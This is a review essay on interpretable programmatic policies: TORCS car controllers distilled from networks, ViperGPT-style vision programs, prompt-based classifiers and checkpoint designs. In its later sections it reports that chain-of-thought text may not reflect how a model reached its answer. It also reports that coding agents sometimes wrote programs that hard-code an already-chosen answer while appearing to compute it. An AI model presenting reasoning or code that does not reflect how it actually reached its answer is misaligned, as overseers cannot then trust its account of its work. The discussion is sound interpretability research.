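Searching directly for a program with a high reward works badly, because a small change to a program can turn a good lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues' algorithm, NDPS, therefore trains a neural policy first and then looks for a program e whose actions are close to those of the network N:

distance = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over all recorded situations h

A small grammar, called a sketch, restricts the search to programs made of PID controllers and `if` statements that switch between them. A PID controller pushes a measured quantity, such as engine speed, towards a target. Its output is a weighted sum of the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative).

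The search has five steps:

1. The network drives a lap, and NDPS records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. NDPS fits a pool of short programs to this record and keeps the one that collects the most reward.
3. This program drives a lap. For the situations it meets, NDPS looks up what the network would have done and adds these examples to the record.
4. NDPS tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers and keeps the one closest to the network.
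5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 matters because a program that imitates the network imperfectly soon reaches situations the network never entered. If the program drifts towards a wall, a record of good driving contains no example of how to recover. With either step 3 or the sketch removed, NDPS found no program within twelve hours that could complete a lap.

| | Neural policy | NDPS program | Program without `if` |
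|---|---|---|---|
| Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 | 1:01.60 |
| Lap time, Aalborg | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 | 2:45.13 |
| Variation in steering, CG-Speedway-1 | 0.60 | 0.13 | – |
| Variation in steering, Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 | – |

The program was slower than the network but steered much more smoothly, as measured by the standard deviation of its steering actions. It was also more robust to sensor failures. When the readings for engine speed and track position failed half of the time, it drove 1,477 metres of the Aalborg track before crashing, compared with 71 metres for the network.

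### Reading the acceleration program

The final controller contains no neural network. This is its acceleration program for Aalborg, in shortened form:

`if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 then PID(0.44) else PID(0.40)`

PID(T) = 3.97 × (T − r) + 0.01 × (sum of T − r over the last five readings) + 48.79 × (r_previous − r)

Here r is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and T is its target. *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013), the manual for a TORCS competition, defines `TrackPos` as 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges, and gives the gas pedal a range of 0 to 1. This `if` runs only one branch, instead of blending both as the mouse programs do.

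When the car is centred, the branch raises the output by 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159 from the proportional term and 0.01 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.002 from the integral term, which together are about a sixth of the pedal's range. The derivative term has the same effect when the engine speed falls by just 0.0033 between two readings, so the natural summary, "if the car is centred, accelerate", overstates the branch's effect.

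The branch also has few opportunities to fire. Its condition covers a thousandth of the track's width, or one centimetre on a track ten metres wide. The simulator updates every 20 milliseconds, so a lap of Aalborg has about 7,900 readings. If the car's positions were spread evenly over the track, the branch would fire for about eight of them, or 0.16 seconds per lap. The true figure is probably higher because the steering program aims for the centre line. If the positions were spread evenly over only the middle tenth of the track, the figure would be 1.6 seconds. The car might also settle on the centre line along a straight, which would make the branch fire more often. But a car that drifts sideways across the line at one metre per second moves two centimetres between updates, so it will miss the one-centimetre window about half the time.

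Verma and colleagues do not report how often the branch fired, but the programs without `if` provide some indirect evidence. On Aalborg, the program with the branch was six seconds faster than the one without it. The branch raises the target by 10 percent. Even if the car's speed rose in proportion, the car would have to cover about 40 percent of the lap within five millimetres of the centre line to save that much time. It seems more likely that the two searches ended with different numbers elsewhere in the programs.

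The program for CG-Speedway-1 has an even narrower window, 0.0001 on either side of the centre. Its integral term has a weight of 5.02, so its branch adds 1.04 to the output, enough to take the pedal from no gas to full gas. The program without `if` was only 0.04 seconds slower on this track, so a branch with such a large effect on the pedal probably almost never runs.

The word "target" is also slightly misleading, because the engine can settle below 0.40. At a constant engine speed r, the derivative term is zero and the last five errors are equal, so the usual branch outputs 4.02 × (0.40 − r). If the car needs a fifth of full gas to keep its speed, the engine settles at 0.35. An integral term normally removes such a gap by accumulating the error for as long as it lasts, but this one covers only the last five readings.

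A better summary would be "keep the engine speed steady, somewhat below 0.40". The program uses only two of the 29 sensors, and neither measures the road ahead, so the car cannot slow down before a bend and must always drive slowly enough to get round a sharp one.

### What the proofs cover

Software can prove properties of a program this short. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. We can check this by hand, since the change in engine speed contributes at most about 0.32 and switching branches adds 0.16, for a total of 0.48. The bound is rather weak, because 0.49 is about half the range of the pedal.

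The paper reports a similar proof for steering, that if the track position changes by less than 0.006 in total, the steering changes by less than 0.11. The printed steering programs do not satisfy this bound. The one for Aalborg multiplies the latest change in position by 49.98, so a single change of 0.005 moves the steering by about 0.25. Either the bound or the printed program must differ from what the software verified. Such a mismatch would be much harder to notice in a network with three layers of 600 units.

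They also proved that the acceleration output always lies between −54.53 and 53.03, although they note that such bounds are not very useful in TORCS because the simulator clips the actions. All these properties concern the program alone. Proving that the car stays on the track would also require a model of the car and the track.

### Explaining the program and explaining the network

Reading the program shows exactly how the program drives, but it shows how the network drives only to the extent that the program imitates it. On the Aalborg track, the program took 45 percent longer per lap than the network and varied its steering about a quarter as much. It later completed tracks on which the network crashed. Verma and colleagues present the smoothness and the transfer as advantages, and they are if the program is meant to replace the network. But wherever the two drive differently, the program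 is a wrong description of the network.

They do not report how often the final program chose the same action as the network, a measure other work calls fidelity. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a neural policy for landing a simulated spacecraft into a decision tree and a logistic regression. The tree agreed with the network in 78 percent of situations but collected only 46 percent of the network's reward. The logistic regression agreed in 73 percent of situations and collected 198 percent of the reward. So the policy that imitates the network more closely can be the worse controller, and fidelity and reward cannot substitute for each other.

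Even perfect fidelity would show only that the program and the network produce the same actions in the tested situations. The network might compute those actions without comparing the engine speed to any target. The same limit applies to programs fitted to parts of a network.

### PROPEL: improving the program through a network

Distilling a finished network has a practical drawback as well, because the network may have learned to drive in a way that no short program can copy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, which alternates between improving a neural correction and fitting a new program:

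1. Start with a simple program π, such as a hand-written PID controller.
2. Keep π fixed and train a network f so that the sum π(s) + λf(s) collects more reward. The small constant λ keeps the sum close to π.
3. Fit a new program to imitate this sum, with the same kind of imitation as in NDPS.
4. Discard f and repeat from the new program.

Because the sum never moves far from a program, each imitation step should lose less. Verma and colleagues prove that over T rounds, the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best possible program by at most the order of

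σ√(1/T + ε) + β

where ε is the imitation error, σ measures the noise in the training gradients and β their bias. The imitation errors therefore do not build up from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is a strong assumption for a car that can crash.

They trained each method 25 times per track. The table gives the median of the best lap times, with the share of runs that crashed:

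| Track | Neural policy | NDPS | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 79 s, 24% | 108 s, 24% | 94 s, 4% |
| E-Road | 90 s, 28% | 127 s, 28% | 119 s, 4% |
| Aalborg | 101 s, 40% | 163 s, 40% | 147 s, 12% |
| Ruudskogen | crashed, 68% | crashed, 68% | 125 s, 16% |
| Alpine-2 | crashed, 92% | crashed, 92% | 257 s, 16% |

NDPS crashed exactly as often as the networks it imitated, but PROPEL crashed much less often. Much of this improvement came from PROPEL's hand-written starting program, which was very slow (313 seconds on G-Track) but never crashed. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, it crashed in 68 percent of runs on Ruudskogen and 92 percent on Alpine-2, as the networks did.

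One of PROPEL's acceleration programs has the same form as the Aalborg program above, but its window is eleven times wider, at 0.011 on either side of the centre. The branch raises the target from 0.39 to 0.45, which adds about 0.21 through the proportional term. "Centred, so accelerate" describes this program somewhat better than the Aalborg one, though the window is still only 11 centimetres wide on a ten-metre track.

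### When the neural correction stays

PROPEL returns only the program, but some methods keep the network in the deployed controller. The action is then h(s) = e(s) + f(s), where e is a program and f is a neural correction, as in the first section.

*Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines a network with a fixed controller in this way, and in TORCS the fixed part is a PID controller like the ones above. The fixed controller makes training less noisy but introduces some bias.

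Suppose a controller h combined PROPEL's starting program e with a strong correction f and lapped G-Track in 80 seconds. The program alone takes 313 seconds, so f would be responsible for nearly all of the improvement, and the readable part of h would describe a much slower driver.

The size of f does not reliably measure its influence, because the pedal has limits. If e outputs 3, a correction of −1 still leaves the pedal at full gas, but if e outputs 0, a correction of 1 takes it from nothing to full gas. An average over the lap can also hide a correction that is zero on the straights but determines the car's actions in every bend. Switching f off to see how e drives alone is more informative, as is comparing the actions of e and h after clipping, especially in bends.

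### How researchers have measured readability

Verma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment, and offered their printed programs as examples. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) proposed an automatic test. One language model explains a program in everyday language, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. A third rejects explanations that contain programming jargon, since an explanation could otherwise restate the code line by line. The score measures how closely the best of five reconstructions matches the original program's behaviour.

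Bashir and colleagues used obfuscated programs as controls. These do the same thing as the originals but are deliberately hard to read. For ten classical programming tasks, they took winning entries from a contest for unreadable C code. For a strategy game, they added useless lines to 20 synthesised policies (for example, 10 or 23 lines each) and 10 human-written ones. The scores fell as the obfuscation increased.

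This is evidence that the score responds to clutter. Bashir and colleagues caution that the model, GPT-4, may have more information about such games than the intended reader, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard. A stronger model might also disregard the useless lines, which would raise the scores without making the programs easier for people to understand. The test would also fail to detect the misreading of the acceleration program. Explanations may include numbers, so a model could write that the target engine speed is higher within 0.001 of the centre. The second model could then rebuild the program exactly, while a human reader might still believe that the branch matters.

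Querying language models is too slow for very large experiments, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used two simpler proxies for simulatability. The time a computer takes to calculate one action stands for the effort of working it out by hand, and the program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading it all. They distilled neural policies into about 40,000 linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks, then rewrote those for simple control tasks as plain Python with every operation spelled out. Without this rewriting, policies of the same kind scored almost the same whatever their size, because the software hid the differences.

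Trees were easier to read than neural networks when measured by calculation time, which agrees with earlier user studies. Those studies were about models that classify data, however, and Kohler and colleagues ran none of their own. When measured by size, a small neural network could be easier to read than a tree, because understanding a tree's whole policy means reading every branch, while computing one action means following a single path. No type of policy had the best trade-off between readability and reward on all tasks. A neural network was best for landing the simulated spacecraft and a tree for the video game Pong. In Seaquest, a game with 180 input values, none of the distilled policies reached the reward that counts as solving it.

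These proxies measure effort but don't account for meaning. Replacing `TrackPos` with `x7` would make the program smaller without changing the calculation time, so the program would count as slightly more readable.

Tests with people can also fail to show whether they understand a distilled policy. Qian and colleagues showed 50 participants situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a distilled decision tree, and asked them to work out the tree's action. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed features from a neural network. In one worked example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 13 (6.81) is above 0.81, feature 7 (0.00) is below 1.97, and feature 11 (11.71) is below 20.08. A person can follow these steps perfectly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The task also measures how well people can simulate the tree, which only imitates the network.

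Other recent work still leaves human studies for later. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learn programs that decide which job a factory machine should do next. They call the programs human-readable but defer tests with human subjects, as Hu, Zhang and Baier also did for DiPRL. One of their programs starts with this condition:

`1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0`

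The five quantities have clear definitions. AM, for example, is the share of machines that are free. If all five are 0.5, the condition is true, and the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST, which describes the balance of the shortest remaining operation times, rises to 0.7, the condition is false, and a second weighted sum makes the program choose the job with the fewest operations remaining. A manager could verify this with a calculator but would struggle to explain why the rule is sensible.

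### Do programs generalise better than networks?

The strongest practical argument for programmatic policies was that they work in new environments. In Verma and colleagues' 2018 experiments, every program completed two unfamiliar tracks, and every network crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs succeeded because they drove slowly. To test this, they trained networks with a more cautious reward:

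reward = βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track, and d its distance from the centre. The original reward has β = 1, and the cautious one has β = 0.5. When the car points straight along the track, the reward is V(β − |d|). If d is measured like `TrackPos`, going faster then increases the original reward anywhere on the track. It increases the cautious reward only in the middle half of the track and decreases it outside that.

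| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (10 of 13) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (9 of 13) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (4 of 4) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (4 of 4) |

The brackets show how many of the networks that had learned their training track also completed the new one. Neural policies can therefore generalise on these tracks, and on Ruudskogen they were much faster than the program. But training was unreliable, since only 13 of 30 networks learned CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of 15 learned Aalborg.

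The acceleration program supports Rajabpour and colleagues' explanation. A controller that holds a modest engine speed and ignores the road ahead will drive a new track much as it drove the old one, and will complete it if no bend is too sharp for that speed. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that NDPS and PROPEL would lose their advantage if they found faster programs for the training tracks.

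PROPEL's own transfer results are mixed. Across 20 pairings of a training track with a new track, its programs completed the new track in 10 and the neural policies in 2. But eight of the pairings used Ruudskogen or Alpine-2 as the training track, and most of the networks trained on those two had not learned to complete even the training track. In the two pairings where the networks transferred, they were faster than the programs.

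The choice of inputs can matter as much as the form of the policy. In Karel, where a robot performs tasks on a grid, earlier work found that programs transferred from small grids to 100-by-100 grids better than networks did. The programs used only readings from the robot's immediate surroundings. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same readings plus its last action, and it transferred perfectly on four of five tasks. With local readings, a robot can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in the task's mazes at any size. On the fifth task, which involves collecting markers, both the network and the programs failed on the large grid.

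Neither approach reliably got a car out of a tight parking space. Two of the 30 programs handled all 100 test situations and none of the 15 networks did, but the networks succeeded slightly more often on average, 18 percent of the time against 16 percent for the programs.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better on problems that require data structures such as queues. They used a language model to write a program for large, open mazes, and after 21 rounds of revision it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that finds a shortest path in a maze of any size. A recurrent network solved about one maze in ten. The comparison is uneven because the program could look up every wall and the location of the goal, while the network received only local readings. The result does show that a language model can supply a complete, well-known algorithm, which none of the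 searches described so far could have assembled from their small languages.

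## Programs written by language models that call other models

Most systems described so far got their programs from a trained parser or by searching over programs in a small domain-specific language (DSL). A large language model can instead write the program in Python, so there is no need to train a parser or design a DSL. The program can also call existing general-purpose networks.

*Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduced VisProg, which prompts the language model GPT-3 with a few instructions and their matching programs, then has it write programs for new instructions. Each line of a program calls a ready-made vision model, an image-processing routine or a Python function (survey *From Structure to Synergy*, 2026). VisProg's tasks include answering questions about images and editing them. It collects the output of each step into what Gupta and Kembhavi call a visual rationale.

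*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) used Codex, a language model for code, to write ordinary Python. Codex receives the question and a description of the available functions, with examples, but not the image or the code inside the functions. In one example, the question is how many muffins each child in a photograph can have for it to be fair. The program finds 8 muffins and 2 children, and returns 8 // 2 = 4.

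A program of this kind explains a single answer. ViperGPT uses a language model to write a new program for every question, and no one can predict that program by reading the model. By contrast, a NEAR program is the whole classifier, so someone who has read it knows how it will classify the next video.

### One program, line by line

Another of Surís and colleagues' queries is "Drink with zero alcohol", for which the system should return the right part of a photograph. This is the program with shortened variable names:

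| Line | What runs | What the line hides |
|---|---|---|
| `drinks = image.find("drink")` | GLIP, an object detector, returns a crop for each drink | what GLIP treats as a drink |
| `for d in drinks:` | Python takes the crops in order | nothing |
| `name = d.simple_query("What is this?")` | BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, names the drink | how BLIP-2 recognises it |
| `a = llm_query(f"Does the {name} have alcohol?")` | GPT-3 answers from the text alone | where the answer comes from |
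| `if a == "no": return d` | Python returns the crop | nothing |

Suppose the photograph shows a bottle of wine and a bottle of alcohol-free beer. GLIP returns two crops, BLIP-2 names them "wine" and "beer", GPT-3 answers "yes" both times, and the program returns nothing. The trace shows that the mistake arose at the BLIP-2 step, where the name "beer" left out that the drink is alcohol-free. The control flow shows that GPT-3 could not have corrected this, because it receives only the name.

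Other programs contain much less. The description that Codex receives includes an example for the question of what is in front of a horse, and its program passes the whole question to `simple_query`. A comment explains that questions about relations, such as "next to" or "behind", should go to the model directly. Several other examples fall back on the same call when `find` returns nothing. The limiting case is a program with one line:

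`return image.simple_query(question)`

This program is perfectly faithful, but it tells a reader nothing about how BLIP-2 found the answer.

Surís and colleagues say that their approach, unlike module networks, guarantees "faithfulness by construction". This is true of the control flow. Their modules are also frozen, so joint training cannot shift one module's function to another. But they did not measure module-wise faithfulness, because they had no labels for the intermediate steps.

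### Where ViperGPT's gains came from

Surís and colleagues compared ViperGPT with BLIP-2, which can answer questions about images without a program. They reported that ViperGPT scored 48.1 percent and BLIP-2 44.7 percent on GQA, where questions involve several steps. On OK-VQA, where questions require outside knowledge, ViperGPT scored 51.9 percent and BLIP-2 45.9 percent.

Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, pointed out that ViperGPT had used a different selection of modules for each dataset, and reran it with the same full set on every dataset. The published ViperGPT scores were on average 8.7 points higher over the two datasets than BLIP-2 scored in the paper's own runs, but ViperGPT with the full set was 0.8 points worse than BLIP-2. They attribute the original gain to the choice of modules for each task. Some of the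 drop may have another cause, since the original prompts for each task were not public and they could not reproduce the published system exactly.

They then removed BLIP-2 from ViperGPT, and in another version removed everything except BLIP-2. A further system, successive prompting, uses no code at all. A language model asks BLIP-2 one follow-up question at a time, in ordinary English, until it can answer the original question. The table averages their results over four benchmarks with free answers and two with multiple-choice answers, in percent:

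| | Free answers, language model as judge | Free answers, matched to annotators' words | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 60 | 44 | 32 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 59 | 46 | 44 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 49 | 22 | 38 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 (better of two prompts) | 56 | 44 | 53 |
| Successive prompting | 51 | 39 | 64 |

With BLIP-2 as its only module, ViperGPT kept 95 percent of its performance on free-answer questions and improved on multiple-choice questions. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that BLIP-2 accounts for most of ViperGPT's performance. They also say that these programs often call BLIP-2 in a single step, in which case the program may add nothing.

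They also report that ViperGPT keeps 84 percent of its performance on free-form answers without BLIP-2, and they take this as a sign of robustness. That result depends heavily on the scoring, because ViperGPT keeps only about half under the standard method, which looks for the annotators' words. They prefer the language model as a judge because word matching rejects "riding a horse" when the annotators wrote "horseback riding". In a manual check, the judge was right in 93 percent of disagreements, but the check did not include answers from the version without BLIP-2. The 95 percent figure is more reliable, because the standard method gives a similar result, 97 percent.

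Programs are useful for questions that involve counting, comparing or combining things, but they can reduce accuracy when a question only requires recognizing something. On GQA, ViperGPT scored 80 percent on whether an object is present, compared with 72 percent for BLIP-2, and 68 percent compared with 62 on questions that combine objects logically. On questions about which of two categories an object belongs to, ViperGPT scored 53 percent and BLIP-2 scored 84. The table's caption calls these figures failure rates, but they match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper.

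### How to measure what the program contributes

ViperGPT's problem is general. The more a single module can do, the less the rest of the program has to do, and the less a reader learns from the program. The catch-all module in Subramanian and colleagues' text networks caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

One test is to replace the whole program with a single model call and compare the answers question by question. For "How many black cats are in the image?", the usual program finds the cats, keeps the black ones and counts them, while the replacement asks BLIP-2 the question directly. Suppose that on 100 such questions the program is right on 70, the single call is right on 66, and both are right on 64. The program is then right on six questions that the single call gets wrong, and wrong on two that the single call gets right. On the other 92, using the program makes no difference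 to whether the answer is right.

This test measures how often the program is needed. The program may still have done some of the reasoning in the other 92 cases, because two different procedures can reach the same answer. A program that counts cats, for example, does count them even if another procedure would give the same number. How much of the reasoning is visible also depends on how many programs hand the entire question to one module.

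Surís and colleagues also tested programs by disabling one part at a time. They replaced a module with an uninformative default, so that `find`, for example, always returned the full image, and measured how much worse the same programs performed. On RefCOCO, a dataset for locating described objects in images, disabling Python operations reduced performance about as much as disabling vision modules.

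On RefCOCO, ViperGPT's programs could not call `simple_query`, so no single module could answer the whole question. ViperGPT scored 72.0 percent, while its detector, GLIP, scored 55.0 percent on its own. This 17-point gain is far larger than the gains over BLIP-2 on GQA and OK-VQA. Some of it presumably comes from the other models that the programs call, such as one that checks whether an object has a given property. But the programs had to combine these models to find the right object, so more of the reasoning was visible.

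### Executed code and written reasoning

Language models can also explain an answer without code by first writing out their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. Suppose a model writes that there are 8 muffins and 2 children, so each child gets 4. The network computed the "4" from all the preceding text, including the original question, and may have been likely to produce that answer before it wrote any steps. If someone changes the 8 in the reasoning to a 10, the network may still write 4, whereas a Python interpreter given `10 // 2` returns 5.

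Splitting a task into separate calls might make written reasoning more faithful, because the rest of the task cannot influence a call that receives only "How many muffins are there?" *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested this on four question-answering tasks. Answering each sub-question in its own call gave the most faithful reasoning but the lowest accuracy. Writing the sub-questions and their answers in one continuous text scored between this method and ordinary chain of thought on both. The experiments used only one model, and the result depends on how one measures faithfulness. Separate calls also don't guarantee faithfulness, since the Decomposer of Cao and colleagues learned to put the final answer into its sub-questions.

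Later program-writing systems combine code and written reasoning more closely. According to *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs* (2026), PyVision and OpenThinkImg (both 2025) let the model write its own tools for each question instead of choosing from a fixed list. The paper also argues that such code can hide a scene's geometry in variables and loops. RECODE (2025) turns an image into code that redraws it, according to *Vision2Code* (2026). In *pySpatial* (2026), a language model writes programs that call tools for three-dimensional scenes. The paper calls these programs "inherently interpretable" because researchers can inspect and change them.

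In many of these systems, the model that writes the code can also see the image, so it can work out the answer first and then write code that merely presents it. Codex, which wrote ViperGPT's programs, could not see the image, so the programs had to call a module to get any information about it.

In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 500 visual tasks, each with a picture and an instruction. The agents wrote programs that draw the solution as a video. (One agent, OpenAI's Codex, shares its name with the older model in ViperGPT.) The agents scored between 0.89 and 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for the best model that generates video directly.

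In one task, the agent sees three circles of increasing size and must choose which of four candidates comes next. Claude Code's program measures widths of 21, 39 and 57 pixels, finds a constant difference of 18, predicts a next width of 75 and looks for the candidate that matches. Codex's program contains only fixed coordinates and highlights the right candidate without measuring anything, but the two agents received the same score.

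Luo and colleagues distinguished such programs by rerunning 1,385 successful ones on a different picture from the same kind of task. They call a program depictive if its answer follows the new picture and propositional if it draws the old answer again. The remaining programs fell in between.

| Type of task | Depictive | Propositional |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 67% | – |
| Transforming objects | 45% | 6% |
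| Finding an abstract rule | 33% | 26% |
| Applying knowledge | 27% | 28% |

On tasks that need knowledge, more than a quarter of the programs only reproduce a conclusion that the agent had already reached. The interpreter executes every line of such a program, but the reasoning happened earlier, inside the language model. The depictive shares may be somewhat too high, because they include programs that fail while measuring the new picture. Answer quality does not indicate how many programs are depictive, since Codex had the highest overall score but a smaller depictive share (35 percent) than Claude Code (61 percent).

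*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) separates reading the image from computing the answer. The model inspects the image and writes a state, which for a box-pushing puzzle lists the positions of the walls, the player, the box and the goal. It also writes a function, `solve(state)`, which must compute the answer without access to the image. The state and function resemble the table and executor of NS-VQA, except that the model defines the state's fields and writes the code for each puzzle.

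The model could still write a function that ignores the state and returns a fixed answer. Jin and colleagues tested for this on 400 questions that the system had answered correctly. They kept each program unchanged and edited its state so that a different answer became right and a fixed answer would fail. The programs gave the new answer in 98.0 percent of cases on one benchmark and 93.5 percent on another. When the edits should not have changed the answer, it stayed correct in 100 and 98.5 percent of cases, respectively.

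This is strong evidence that the programs compute their answers from the states. It covers only questions the system got right, and it does not show whether a state describes its image correctly.

Comparing Vis2State with the same model answering directly is a version of the single-call test. On 1,800 algorithmic puzzles, Vis2State corrected 295 wrong answers and made 16 right answers wrong. On 1,000 visual logic questions, it corrected 238 and made 102 wrong. Many of the algorithmic puzzles depend on search and exact computation, which programs do well. Requiring an explicit state, which makes the program more readable, also improved accuracy by 1 to 6 points over the same tools without one, but it used 1.7 to 2.8 times as many output tokens.

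### Prompts as modules

A language model can also serve as the module itself, with a written instruction in place of a name like `is_car`. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, build classifiers called LLM-Symbolic Programs (LSPs) in this way. Their DSL has only three constructs:

- `x`, the input;
- `LLM(x, s)`, which asks a language model to classify x according to the instruction s;
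- `switch`, which chooses the next step according to that classification.

The result is a decision tree with a prompt at each node. Unlike ViperGPT's programs, it classifies every input, so a person can read it once and apply it to new cases. The learning algorithm grows the tree from an empty program:

1. Run the current program on a batch of labelled examples and find the leaf of the tree with the most errors.
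2. Show a language model random samples of the examples at this leaf, and ask it to summarise rules that separate the classes. This gives up to eight candidate prompts.
3. Keep the four prompts that classify these examples best, and extend the program with each of them.
4. Keep the four best programs overall and repeat, for at most four rounds.

Suppose a program for three species makes 12 errors, nine of them on images it labels as species A. The algorithm then learns the next prompt only from images the program labels as A, so the prompt can focus on what distinguishes species A from the species mistaken for it.

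Wang and colleagues tested the method on creatures from Palworld, a video game that came out after the training data of most language models at the time had been collected. The models therefore had to rely on the learned rules and could not simply recall the creatures. The comparison is with ProtoTree, a decision tree whose nodes check whether an image contains something similar to a stored image patch. People with no background in machine learning also received the programs and classified images by following them:

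| | Accuracy of the program | Accuracy of people following it |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 84.3% | 72.7% |
| LSP, rules written by Gemini | 84.8% | – |
| LSP, rules written by GPT-4V | 95.7% | 90.4% |

The LSP is clearly more accurate than ProtoTree only when the stronger model writes the rules. The human results are among the few in this field where people had to use a program instead of rating it. The paper does not give the number of raters, and the reported averages and spreads would be consistent with just two per program. It also scores people against the true species, so the figures measure how well the rules teach the task, not how well people can predict the program's output.

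On text, the LSPs averaged 77 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for the best method that learns a single prompt. Some of the programs were readable but inaccurate. The one for distinguishing two species of waxwing from written descriptions was right only 66 percent of the time.

### What a prompt leaves out

Wang and colleagues call a prompted language model inherently interpretable because its instruction is in natural language. In their notation, the module with instruction s is

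f_{s,θ}(y | x) = f_θ(y | x, s)

where y is the label and θ stands for the parameters of the language model. The program prints s, but the output depends on s and θ together, and nobody can read θ.

Unlike a name such as `is_car`, a prompt is part of the computation, because rewriting it can change what the module does. How closely the model follows the prompt is an open question.

Experiments on transferring programs between models show how much a program's behaviour depends on the model that runs it. In one task the inputs are strings such as "x1=A1; x2=B1; x3=C1", and a hidden decision tree determines the label. The task requires no perception, so differences in accuracy come from how the models apply the instructions. Programs written by GPT-4 were 99.5 percent accurate when GPT-4 ran them, 74.5 percent when GPT-3.5 did and 57.7 percent when Gemini did. The same text therefore produced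 three quite different classifiers, and a reader would have had to test it with each model to tell how it would behave.

People can also get different results from the model when they follow the same rules. On one set of water creatures, the program was 97.5 percent accurate, while people using its rules averaged 75 percent. The difference may be due to chance because there were so few raters, but the model may also have used cues that the rules don't mention. Newer models probably follow simple rules more reliably, which would make the prompt a better guide to the module's behaviour.

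One way to check whether a model follows the rule in a prompt is to swap the rule's labels. If the rule assigns creatures with striped tails to species A and those with plain tails to species B, swapping the two names should swap the answers. A model that recognises the species in some other way will tend to keep its old answers, much as the Reader of Cao and colleagues learned to ignore the passage it was given.

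### Pretrained models as perception

The case for optimism about these systems rests largely on grounding. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, argue that training a network through a single program encourages reasoning shortcuts. A foundation model, which is a large model trained for many uses, has learned its concepts from far more varied data, so they propose prompting one for the symbols and leaving the reasoning to an ordinary program.

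In these tests, accuracy alone was not a reason to prefer this approach. The best of the trained systems beat the prompted models by 11 points on adding five handwritten digits, 25 on handwritten arithmetic and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves. The prompted models won by 15 points on CLEVR and 39 on working out family relations from a text. These models dated from early 2025 or before, and the gap narrowed with larger models.

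The symbols provide stronger evidence. Stein and colleagues examined questions that Scallop, a system trained through a logic program, answered correctly and the prompted model Gemini answered wrongly. Scallop's network had produced the true symbols in 14 percent of these cases on CLEVR, 16 percent on leaves and none on family relations. For one leaf, it labelled the edge finely toothed, which led to the right species, while Gemini labelled the edge smooth. When people judged such leaves, about 60 percent of their judgements contradicted Scallop on the edge and on the shape, although people also often disagreed with each other.

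Scallop's advantage in these cases therefore came mostly from wrong symbols that happened to give right answers. But the comparison includes only cases where Gemini had failed, many of them with ambiguous images, so it doesn't show how often either system's symbols are right in general. A fairer test used slightly noisy images. On handwritten arithmetic, the noise lowered the trained system's score by 21 points and the prompted system's by 6.

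They also give a debugging example, in which a CLEVR question asks for the material of a green cylinder the same size as a yellow metal cube. The system answered "rubber", but the right answer was "metal". The intermediate symbols showed that Gemini had classified the cylinder as rubber, an easy mistake in that image. NS-VQA's table would have shown such an error just as clearly, but NS-VQA needed thousands of labelled scenes to fill in its table, whereas Gemini needed only a prompt.

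People wrote the programs in these experiments, and Stein and colleagues named choosing the symbols and program as the main remaining problem. Vis2State solves this problem automatically for many puzzles, but perception is still a weak point. Vis2State corrected only 55 percent of the mistakes that its model made through misperception when answering directly.

### Checkpoints that carry the computation

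*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) makes readable intermediate values a design requirement for AI systems. A model has generative interpretability if its computation passes through checkpoints that people can understand without a separate tool to decode them. Later steps must also depend on each checkpoint's value, so that changing the value changes the result in a predictable way.

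Yang's example is a system that handles a customer's refund request. The refund amount is a checkpoint where a person or a rule can stop or correct the process before any money moves. A chain of thought does not count as a checkpoint, because the answer may not depend on what the text says. A concept bottleneck model has only one layer of readable values. Yang asks for several, so that an auditor can trace a bad result to the step that caused it. Yang does not ask for the whole model to be readable, arguing that this would severely limit what it can represent.

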